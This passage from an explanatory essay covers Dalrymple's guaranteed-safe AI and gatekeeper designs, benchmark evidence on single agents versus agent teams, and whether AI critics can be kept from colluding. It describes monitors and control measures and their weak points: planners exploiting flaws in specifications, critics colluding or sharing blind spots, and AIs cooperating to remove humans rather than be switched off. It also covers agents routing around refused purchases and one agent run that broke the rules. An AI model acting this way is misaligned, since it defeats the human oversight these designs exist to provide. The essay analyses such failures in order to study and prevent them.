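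The company could also shorten the run. At a risk of 0.003 per day, three full days is the longest run that keeps the total risk under 1 percent. But repeated three-day runs add up to the same total risk as one continuous run of the same combined length, unless the company learns something between runs that narrows the range or gives it a reason to stop.

A commenter on Dalrymple's post explained that choosing the credal set involves a trade-off. The set must be broad enough to include a model that exposes any harmful scheme hidden in a policy. But if it is too broad, it will include, for every policy, a model in which that policy leads to disaster, and no useful policy will pass. The commenter thought much of the plan's difficulty lay in choosing this set and that a small working example should be possible. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and said it was on his list.

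*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) deals with the possibility that the whole model is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is certain to be safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent. The proof cannot supply ε, so people have to estimate it from how well the model has predicted the world so far.

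### A family of designs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark realized how similar their research plans were. Its framework covers any design that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee.

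The formal definition has four parts. A policy π gives the probability of each action, based on what the system has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and model a number from 0 to 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The definition allows any method of building the policy, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody understands.

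Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete the test without a failure about 37 percent of the time. The result also applies only to similar conditions, and other drivers may behave differently once they are used to the cars.

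*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The levels for one component do not correspond to those for another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
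| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
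| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | That method combined with a search of internal states |
| 8 | | | A known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
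| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is usually enough, because the program that checks the proof can be a few hundred lines long, which people can read even if the proof itself is far too long for them. But a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator would guarantee only what happens in the simulator.

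Designers can use different levels for different parts of one system, for example describing a sensor very rigorously and people more loosely. The model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the policy is safe in every case. This keeps the model understandable, but a longer list makes the proof harder to find.

The specification also needs an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy it completely. Once every boundary score is zero, the system has nothing left to gain, whereas a machine that makes paperclips can always make more. This removes part of the argument for instrumental convergence, though a system might still seek resources to make sure the scores stay at zero, and the specification would have to rule that out too.

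Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is a good reason to think such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that people could understand it, since the dangerous AI might keep its knowledge in a form only it can use.

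The examples vary greatly in difficulty. One is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the Rust version behaves the same as the original and lacks certain security flaws, and the world model only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A much harder example is an AI that designs ways to stabilize the climate without damaging ecosystems. A later section considers how far such guarantees can extend to the physical world.

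### The gatekeeper and the original programme

ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, says it committed £59 million to Dalrymple's programme to test these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets a smaller goal than ending the acute risk period. The programme aims to show that AI with quantitative guarantees could do better than existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials.

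The central idea is a "gatekeeper", a specialized AI that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent and keeps the agent within agreed safety limits. Its main task is to prove that the agent meets its specification before deployment. Developers would make several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and train them for different jobs. Some would talk with scientists and the public to write the world model and specifications. Dalrymple would keep these copies at roughly human level, since people have to work with them and judge what they write. The copies that search for proofs and train the final system could be far above human level. A formally verified proof checker would check their output, so it would reject an invalid proof even if a highly capable system had written it to deceive people.

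The thesis compares this with the usual evaluation of a model, in which developers try a finite set of questions and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. Dalrymple wants a statement about every starting condition c in an infinite family I:

for all c in I, P(unsafe outcome | c) ≤ p%.

He also gives an example specification, which requires a probability below one in ten thousand that someone suffers a harm under the AI's control that they would not have suffered if the AI had done nothing. If a storm would have cut off a house's power anyway, the AI is not responsible for the blackout, even if the AI could have prevented it. The specification also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is not obvious for a system that already runs the grid.

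*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a different definition of harm. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. This can cover a failure to help, but somebody has to choose the default. The paper presents the definition as a starting point and says that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

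A gatekeeper can also work while the AI is running. Before each action, it must prove that a simple backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If it can't prove this in time, the backup takes over. If the grid starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and the gatekeeper allows only actions that lead to another such state, then by induction the grid always stays recoverable. In practice, each proof will usually show that recovery is very likely rather than certain, and the small risks add up as they did in the hospital example.

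Other monitors would compare incoming data with the world model's predictions. If the two disagree, the proof may no longer apply, and the operators should stop relying on the AI. They cannot always switch it off, however. A self-driving car, for example, needs another system that can bring it safely to a halt, and engineers have to verify that system too.

The original programme had three technical areas, each of which was supposed to disprove a common reason for dismissing the idea:

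- Scaffolding (TA1) would build the modelling language, the proof checker and tools that specialists could use without advanced mathematics. This was to answer people who think that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine Learning (TA2) would train AI to write models, find proofs and produce controllers that pass the checks. It aimed to show in simulation that a controller with proven limits can outperform one without them. It also included a process for the people affected to decide which risks are acceptable.
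- Applications (TA3) would get an organization to use such a system in its actual operations, against the expectation that the economy would adopt only mainstream AI.

TA1 would publish its work openly, so that rival companies and countries could check one another's certificates. TA2 would work in secret. A reliable method for making AI obey any specification would also work for a malicious one, and Dalrymple wrote that success in TA2 would make misuse substantially easier. (ARIA has since expanded the tooling work and turned toward cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains.)

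Dalrymple also used a simple game to examine whether competitors would accept the limits. Two players each choose to develop either safe AI, which comes with guarantees, or mainstream AI. He assumed that safe AI would yield about 17 percent of the usual profits for ten years, and that the chance of causing a catastrophe is 50 percent for mainstream AI and 0.6 percent for safe AI. Each player's payoff is 0.66 if both choose safe AI and 0.28 if both choose mainstream AI. If they choose differently, the safe player gets 0.08 and the other gets 0.51.

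With these numbers, each player does best by copying the other. Two players who trust each other can both choose safety, but if both start with mainstream AI, neither gains by switching alone. A successful programme would therefore make an agreement possible, but would not by itself produce one. The result also depends on the 50 percent figure, which Dalrymple chose to represent minimal confidence rather than estimated from evidence. If the chance of a catastrophe is low enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each player prefers mainstream AI whatever the other does.

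### Where the hard problem goes

In July 2022, five months before Dalrymple published his plan, Nate Soares criticized this kind of plan in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argued with an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. Soares was worried about a "sharp left turn", when an AI suddenly becomes capable in many new areas but its good behaviour does not carry over. He thought that dividing AI into services would not prevent this, because any service powerful enough to matter would contain "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". He also expected undivided systems to end the world before people could use divided ones to save it.

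Drexler replied that his argument against collusion never assumed limited intelligence, but he did not explain how to control a single very capable part. Dalrymple addressed this in his reply, accepting that one part, the planner, would have general intelligence. The formal specification would direct it at the right objective, and the verifier would check the result. A harmful policy fails this check if the harm shows up in the model and violates the specification, whether it comes from a mistake, a misunderstood goal or deliberate deception.

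Dalrymple also conceded part of the criticism. He did not mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem was to build an AI that humanity could happily defer to forever. He thought people would eventually need a more ambitious solution, in which AI learns or discovers human values. He described his own plan as "a compromise", or for optimists a contingency plan, and argued that it was justified because time was short and theory was progressing slowly. In a footnote, he called the AI he wanted to build a "stop-gap" to hold off catastrophe while people work out more of the philosophy.

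A reader replied that the central problem was less ambitious: to build a system that gains enough new understanding to do some impressive task without killing anyone. The reader guessed that in Dalrymple's plan, AI would gain this understanding while building the world model, before any verifier could check a policy. Dalrymple disagreed. He expected the modelling stage mostly to organize science that people already understood, and the superhuman ingenuity to go into engineering, which belongs to the planning stage, where the verifier can check it.

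This is a reasonable answer if known science is enough for the job. If the job needs new science, people will have to judge an AI's discoveries, which the AI will understand better than they do. The verifier can't help with this, because it takes the model as given. A powerful planner may also exploit gaps or mistakes in the model or the specification, even without intending harm, because it searches for policies that score well and some of the best-scoring ones may depend on those flaws. Dalrymple's design therefore turns much of the problem of controlling an AI's motives into the problem of describing the world and its dangers correctly, which people can work on openly and in advance. Soares, whom Kolly and Segerie quote, doubted that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out, but thought he was unusual in having a plan that was "maybe feasible if they do".

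## Do single agents outperform organized systems of components?

In 2019, the critics of AI services expected a single capable agent to outperform a system of separate parts, and nearly eight years of AI development now provide evidence on whether they were right. They could be right because one broadly trained model can replace many narrow ones, or because one agent can do a job better than several agents sharing it. Either could be true without the other, because a single general model can fill every role in an organization, as Drexler's open agency model allows.

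### One model behind many services

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section against what had happened since. A single language model was now translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions, tasks he had pictured specialized systems doing. He had argued that an AGI agent would be more complicated than a set of services. He wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" because they fit many functions inside one system. He added that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though good services left less reason to.

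Drexler kept the rest of the framework. Companies still adapted general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, which made them cheaper and more reliable, and he concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization". He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models and become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". This is a large concession, because if a service can do whatever a general agent does for its user, Drexler disagrees with Shah and Ngo only about how the service is organized internally and whether people can inspect and correct it.

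Matthew Barnett, writing the same year, thought general models had changed the economics of automation. He had taken from Drexler's report, perhaps unfairly, a picture in which developers train a new model for each task and work their way from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Suppose that each of n tasks costs $1 trillion to automate in this way. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion to build and can then learn any task for another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, the two totals are

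separate models: 1,000 × n
one adapted model: 999 + n.

The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion with a separate model for each and about $1.1 trillion with one model adapted to them all. Barnett made up these figures to illustrate the point, but training runs had by then reached around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and nobody would pay for a run that size for every task.

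Barnett concluded that automation would arrive in one "lump", contrary to Hanson's prediction, and that only a few companies could afford to train the general models. Most of the important AI systems would be built from those models and could inherit their flaws, though so few developers would also be easier to control. He still expected specialized systems, but for a different reason from Drexler's. Large general models are expensive to run, so a company that only needs translations will want a smaller version, while an AI chief executive might need as much generality as it can get.

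Barnett makes a strong argument against separately trained services, and the industry has developed much as he described. But his argument doesn't show that one agent should do the whole job, because the cheapest way to build a system of planners, critics and executors is also to adapt one general model to each role.

### One agent against a team

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result and chooses again. A team consists of several such agents exchanging messages. In the largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total limit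 on reasoning rounds.

There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program combined their answers. In a centralized team, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked it. In a decentralized team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team used both an orchestrator and debate. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Relative change | Relative change for worst team |
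|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

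Across all tasks, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than the single agent on average, but the results varied enormously from task to task. To assess a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news, another the company filings and a third the effects on operations, and an orchestrator can combine what they find. A single agent has to research these subjects one after another and tends not to get far with any of them. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and makes the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up effort that the task needed.

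Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of a set of tasks. This effect is hard to separate from that of task structure, because the Minecraft tasks are sequential and the single agent was already good at them. The office tasks don't fit the rule, since the single agent succeeded on 63 percent of them and a decentralized team still did slightly better. If the rule is roughly right, teams will stop helping on more tasks as models improve, but people will keep finding harder tasks where teams do help, much as Shah predicted in 2021.

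Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as a single agent to match its performance. An earlier experiment that let a team think for longer may therefore have measured the effect of the extra thinking rather than of teamwork. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) removed this advantage by giving both sides the same budget of thinking tokens. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, which left almost no room to reason.

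Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that sees all of C could always write the same messages to itself and answer from those, so in principle it can do at least as well as the team.

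In practice, models overlook things in long or cluttered inputs, so a good summary may be more useful than the full text. Tran and Kiela accept this and expect teams to catch up as a single agent uses its context less well. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. Agents that each read different company filings add information from outside it, which is probably part of why teams did so well at financial analysis.

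The result also depends on the team's design. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six published team designs on ten sets of problems, with GPT-4.1 in every role. One design scored 79.7 percent overall, against 76.7 percent for a single agent, and used 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five scored lower than the single agent. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. It scored 22 points higher at following detailed instructions, but solved only 4 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 49 percent for the single agent.

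In one run of ChatEval on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the team's final one. Out of 371 problems, the discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. This counts against any design that relies on AI critics, since a critic can also talk a planner out of a good plan. But in their single run of a separate test that involved searching the web and reading files, a design with a planner and specialized executors scored 46.7 percent, compared with the single agent's 37.6 percent, and used fewer tokens.

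*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks. Adding agents raised accuracy at a roughly proportional cost, but only if the underlying model was good enough, and accuracy peaked before the largest team. Even then, fewer than half of the solved tasks had consistent outcomes across runs. This inconsistency makes such systems a poor basis for the trust Drexler wants people to place in procedures.

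### What it costs to divide information

Drexler's 2019 design restricts what each component knows. Most of the experiments above do not test this, because every agent could see the whole question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model half of a problem each, such as half of a maze, and let them talk. They then compared the pair with one copy that had the whole problem:

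tax = score of one copy with everything − score of two copies with half each.

The 32 tasks were easy for a model working alone, so the difference comes almost entirely from coordination. The weakest of the eleven models lost about half their success rate. Pairs invented facts that were in neither half of the information, failed to ask each other for what they lacked, failed to combine the halves, and accepted answers without working them out again. Success fell most on spatial tasks, because one misunderstanding about where a path starts ruins every later step.

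This loss of accuracy is one drawback of keeping components ignorant, and it should worry anyone who wants to use ignorance as a safety measure. But it fell steadily as models became more capable, and instructions aimed at the four mistakes removed a substantial part of it. More capable models seem to lose less when information is divided and gain less when agents are added. If both trends continue, accuracy will matter less in choosing between a single agent and an organization, and price and safety will matter more.

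For now, teams do better on work that splits into independent lines of inquiry, while a single agent does better when each step depends on a shared and changing state, as in Ngo's essay. Drexler's recent observation that developers increasingly build compound systems is compatible with this, since developers may pick them for tasks that divide well.

### A researcher and a coder

AI research is the most important case for Drexler, whose 2019 argument began with automated research and development. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design experiments by building something very like one of his divided systems.

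A model called the Researcher proposes experiments and interprets the results, and another, the Coder, writes and runs the programs. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder must not reveal the hidden test data it sees. One monitor reads each proposal before it reaches the Coder, and another reads each report before it reaches the Researcher. The pair has 40 hours of computing on a single powerful chip and 120 hours in all. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the Researcher, the system used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, in which experts directed the same Coder.

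Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work to measure research judgment separately from programming. To test whether this had held the models back, they also had Claude Opus 4.8 do everything as a single agent. Its efficiency was 0.80 of the human experts' when it worked alone and 0.84 when a copy of it did the coding, but the divided system could plausibly have been anywhere from 31 percent less efficient than the single agent to 67 percent more efficient. The difference in cost was clearer. The divided system cost $190 per run, including its monitors, and the single agent cost $101. Working alone, the model trained about three times as many networks but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to base decisions on random fluctuations in its scores.

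Both versions are services from the outside, because they deliver a result within a fixed budget and then stop. Internally, the divided version is a small agency, though no person chooses among its plans. The single agent was just as bounded, so the limits on time and computing came from the budget rather than the division, as a commenter on Drexler's open agency post had argued they could. Testing whether the division itself adds safety would require giving both versions a chance to cheat and comparing how often each cheated and how often anyone noticed. If either version kept notes or resources for itself between runs, it would no longer be a bounded service.

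### Whole jobs and standing responsibilities

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

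This is good evidence for Barnett, because one general model now does two fifths of a very mixed set of jobs to a professional standard. It is less informative about whether single agents outperform organized systems. A freelance project has a client, a deliverable and an end, so a system that completes one provides a service in Drexler's sense. The system also chooses its own actions along the way, so it is an agent too, and it may even be a team of agents. *Behold Mythos!*, an overview of the earlier Fable 5, lists parallel subagents, helpers that a model can start and direct by itself, among that model's features. Researchers could check the logs for separate planners, workers and reviewers, then switch the helpers off and rerun the projects on the same budget. If the score fell, that would show that the organization had contributed something. Subagents that one model creates and directs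 would still offer little of the protection Drexler wanted from independent critics.

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, move further from bounded services. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they can "take on ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before anyone asks. A dot might notice a rise in someone's internet bill and look for a better deal, or keep searching for new customers as a small business grows, a task with no natural end. The user gives the dot a goal, and it keeps working between conversations, using its own computer, the user's connected apps and a memory of how the user likes things done, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

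A dot is an agent by any ordinary definition. But it is not yet an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, since its goals come from the user, who decides what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. OpenAI has also kept a little of the separation between proposing and acting. Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that when nobody is asking for anything, a dot may look things up but not change them. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases go through only with the user's approval. This resembles an agency in which the same system writes the plan, recommends it and carries it out, and the person approving a refund knows mostly what the dot has told them.

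The dot's behaviour when someone gets in its way would be the most informative. A user could cancel a responsibility halfway through, or refuse a purchase the dot needs for its goal. A system that merely serves the user should stop or ask what to do next. If the dot looked for another route to the same purchase, or left scheduled jobs running after a pause, it would be starting to show the instrumental behaviour Bostrom described. To count as an agency, it would need an independent reviewer that can block a plan.

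Dots also weaken Drexler's view that companies build agents mostly out of habit or to brag. In his 2023 review, he said he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents have more value. Gwern and Ngo had expected customers to want a system that does the whole job, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI now competes with Meta to sell one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the first release was limited partly because dots need so much computing. OpenAI opened them to more people once its models became more efficient. Customer demand is a practical motive of the kind Drexler had said was missing, though customers may be wrong about what is good for them.

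### The price of a human reviewer

Gwern's argument that faster AI increases the pressure to remove people also applies to reviewers. Suppose an AI takes 100 minutes to do a task and a person takes 50 minutes to review the result. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it finishes in 10 minutes, and the review goes from taking half as long as the task to taking five times as long.

Human review also makes up a larger share of the cost as runs get cheaper. An average run with Claude Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* cost $282, and Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour, so an hour of expert review would add about 42 percent. If the price of a run fell to a tenth, the same hour would cost more than four times as much as the run. Drexler's point that speed matters little in strategic decisions addresses the delay from human review but not the reviewers' wages, which could be considerable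 for a company that makes thousands of such decisions.

Checks by other AI systems don't have this problem. The divided system in *TasteVal* cost nearly twice as much as the single agent, but both become cheaper as models do, so the ratio can stay about the same. Competition therefore gives companies much more reason to remove the people from Drexler's design than to give up its division into roles. A company could keep the planners, critics and monitors but remove the humans who were supposed to choose.

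A company can reduce the time people spend on review without removing them entirely. If someone reviews one task in ten, the average falls from 50 minutes to 5, which is again half of the fast AI's time, but nobody checks the other nine. Reviewing only certain actions, as OpenAI does with payments, works when the harm happens at a recognizable moment. It would not catch Wei Dai's planner, whose plan was made up of steps that each looked harmless. Having AI do the review takes the least human time, but it works only if the reviewers don't cooperate with the system they are reviewing.

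### What would settle the question

The experiments so far leave out much of what Drexler and his critics disagreed about. Nearly all of them give existing models different instructions for different roles. Shah's prediction was about training one system on a whole task, and no study compares a team and a single agent trained from the same starting point. Most of the tasks are short and have answers that a program or another model can check. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their tasks, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They tested only the divided system this way, so it is still unknown whether a single agent would do better when success is hard to define.

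A better test would use projects that last for months and have no simple score, such as running a small business or a research programme. It would compare a single agent with an agency of separate planners, critics and executors built from the same model. Both would have the same total budget, including the wages of any human reviewers. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes measuring how performance relative to resources changes as an organization of agents grows, which would suit this test. Drexler's critics would be right if the single agent's lead kept growing with the length of the projects and the ability of the models. Drexler would be right that organized systems can compete if the agency's cost stayed within a modest and stable multiple of the single agent's. The present evidence on accuracy and price is closer to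 this second outcome, but it comes from tasks that are much easier to divide and check than running a company.

The test would also have to count serious failures, because an agency that costs more can still be the better choice. If p₁ is the chance of a serious failure with a single agent, p₂ the chance with an agency, and L the loss that a failure causes, the agency is worth its extra cost c when

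(p₁ − p₂) × L > c.

In *TasteVal*, the divided system cost $89 more per run. If a failure would cost $10,000, dividing the work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by about 0.9 percentage points. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the single agent's final submission broke the rules in one of 48 runs. If dividing the work prevented every such violation, it would cost about $4,300 per violation prevented, which is too much to prevent a spoiled experiment but very little to prevent an accident in a power station.

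However, the company choosing between the two may not bear the whole loss. If most of the harm would fall on other people, L is small in the company's calculation, and it will choose the single agent even when the agency would be better for society as a whole. The spread of products like dots therefore shows what sells, but not that organized systems would have done the work worse.

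## Can separate AI components be kept from colluding?

AI systems can replace human reviewers only if they don't collude, that is, secretly cooperate against the people who rely on them to check one another. Drexler thinks developers can prevent collusion with fairly ordinary design choices. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently intelligent systems will find a way to cooperate anyway. If he is right, dividing a superintelligent system into planners and critics adds little safety.

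### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

In section 20 of his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler imagines a group of superintelligent oracles, any of which might lie to pursue its own goal. The oracles can most easily collude in lying when the group is small, its members are alike, the scheme still works if one of them defects, and they meet repeatedly and can see what the others did. Collusion is also easier if they all know that these conditions hold.

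Developers can make collusion harder by having several different systems propose answers and others criticize them, since a single critic can expose a lie. Each system starts every question from the same fixed state, so it can't reward or punish another system for what it did earlier. Each also gets only the information its task requires. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to do all this, since competing proposals and varied critics also improve the answers.

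He revised the argument in November 2022, adding limits on communication between the systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats that version almost unchanged. In replies to readers, he also suggested denying the systems a shared clock, so that they can't time a joint move, and having auditors restart a saved copy of a system many times with different questions to check whether its answers are consistent.

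A simple calculation shows why one honest critic matters so much. Suppose a critic earns a reward r for exposing a flaw, and would gain G if the flawed plan got through. If s is the chance that every other critic stays silent, silence pays only when

s × G > r.

If there are 19 other critics, each independently 50 percent likely to stay silent, the chance s that they all do is about one in 500,000, so the gain G would have to be about 500,000 times the reward r. If each is 95 percent likely to stay silent, s rises to about 38 percent, and G only has to be about 2.65 times r.

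Drexler is responding to people who assume that no design can prevent collusion. He claims only that some designs can, so he doesn't count an example of a bad design as a counterargument. One reader found this standard unhelpful, because people choosing what to work on need to know how likely an approach is to succeed. Drexler agreed that this matters, but he had been waiting since 2015 for someone to make an explicit case that collusion is inevitable.

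### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's answer to the 2022 version imagines twenty systems, all much more intelligent than people, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. He sees "a certain hubris" in expecting a human arrangement to make them choose betrayal. They would not need a secret channel, because each could model the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough of the others to do the same.

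AIs can collude without sharing a goal, as long as their goals are not exact opposites. In one commenter's example, two AIs want to use the universe in different ways, but both would rather get rid of the humans and toss a coin for the universe than let the humans switch them both off. Other commenters hoped that partly well-meaning AIs would side with people instead. Yudkowsky replied that people can't join such a bargain because they can't predict the AIs well enough. If they could, he argued, they could bargain with a single AI and wouldn't need others to guard it.

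In terms of the calculation above, Yudkowsky expects s to be close to 1, because the systems reason about one another so well, and G to be vast compared with any reward a developer can offer. With those values, adding critics changes almost nothing. He also objects that a critic looking for deception has to think about other minds and how they deceive, which is also what it would need to do in order to collude. A system that designs machines, by contrast, never needs to think about minds, and an alarm could go off if it started to.

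Yudkowsky did not claim to have a proof. He accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems with bounded tasks could still design and test defences at a very high level.

The value of G is the weakest point in Yudkowsky's argument. A critic that cares only about its present task gains nothing from a successful conspiracy, so any reward for honesty is enough to keep it honest. Drexler also argues that even in the worst case, where the critics have their own goals, systems intelligent enough to infer that others like them exist would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of catching them. This is reason to think s is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below.

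Dalrymple took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He found Drexler convincing, but thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and a large ensemble. He agreed with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, the chance of collusion probably approaches certainty as the players become superintelligent. His example of such a game was debate, a safety proposal in which two AIs argue against each other before a judge. His own architecture also has a formal verifier, which does not rely on honest components.

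### Critics who miss the same flaw

Critics can also fail together without cooperating at all. Suppose that ten critics review a flawed plan and each has an even chance of catching the flaw. If they err independently, all ten miss it with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot they all share. The chance that nobody catches it becomes

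0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent.

Ninety more critics with the same blind spot would leave this figure at 10 percent.

If the planner is another copy of the same model, the critics become even less useful, because the planner's own checks remove only flaws that the critics could also have caught. Suppose 100 drafts are flawed, ten of them in ways that fall in the model's blind spot, and the planner corrects half of the other 90 before submitting them. The critics then receive 55 flawed plans and miss the same ten, so the share of flawed plans they miss rises from 10 percent to 18 percent.

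Drexler acknowledged to a reader that, for some purposes, a system must treat several copies as one source of information. In this example, ten copies would count as one critic, at least for flaws in the blind spot. Using models from different developers should help, but the evidence suggests it helps less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the errors of 349 models on one set of tests, 71 on another, and 20 in judging résumés. Models often gave the same wrong answer. Two closely related Llama models did so on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, which supports Drexler's advice to use diverse critics. But it was also higher between more accurate models, so the most accurate critics may be among the least independent.

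*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. These figures overstate how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. A surprising event therefore pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have a correlation of 1. The study is better evidence that the models share some weaknesses than of how many they share.

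### Sellers who never speak to each other

Researchers use pricing games to test whether AI systems can cooperate without an agreement. Several language models each run a firm, see one another's past prices and try to earn as much as possible, without being told to collude. Competition should keep prices low, but all the firms earn more if they all keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews the best-known experiments with language models, which are by Fish and colleagues.

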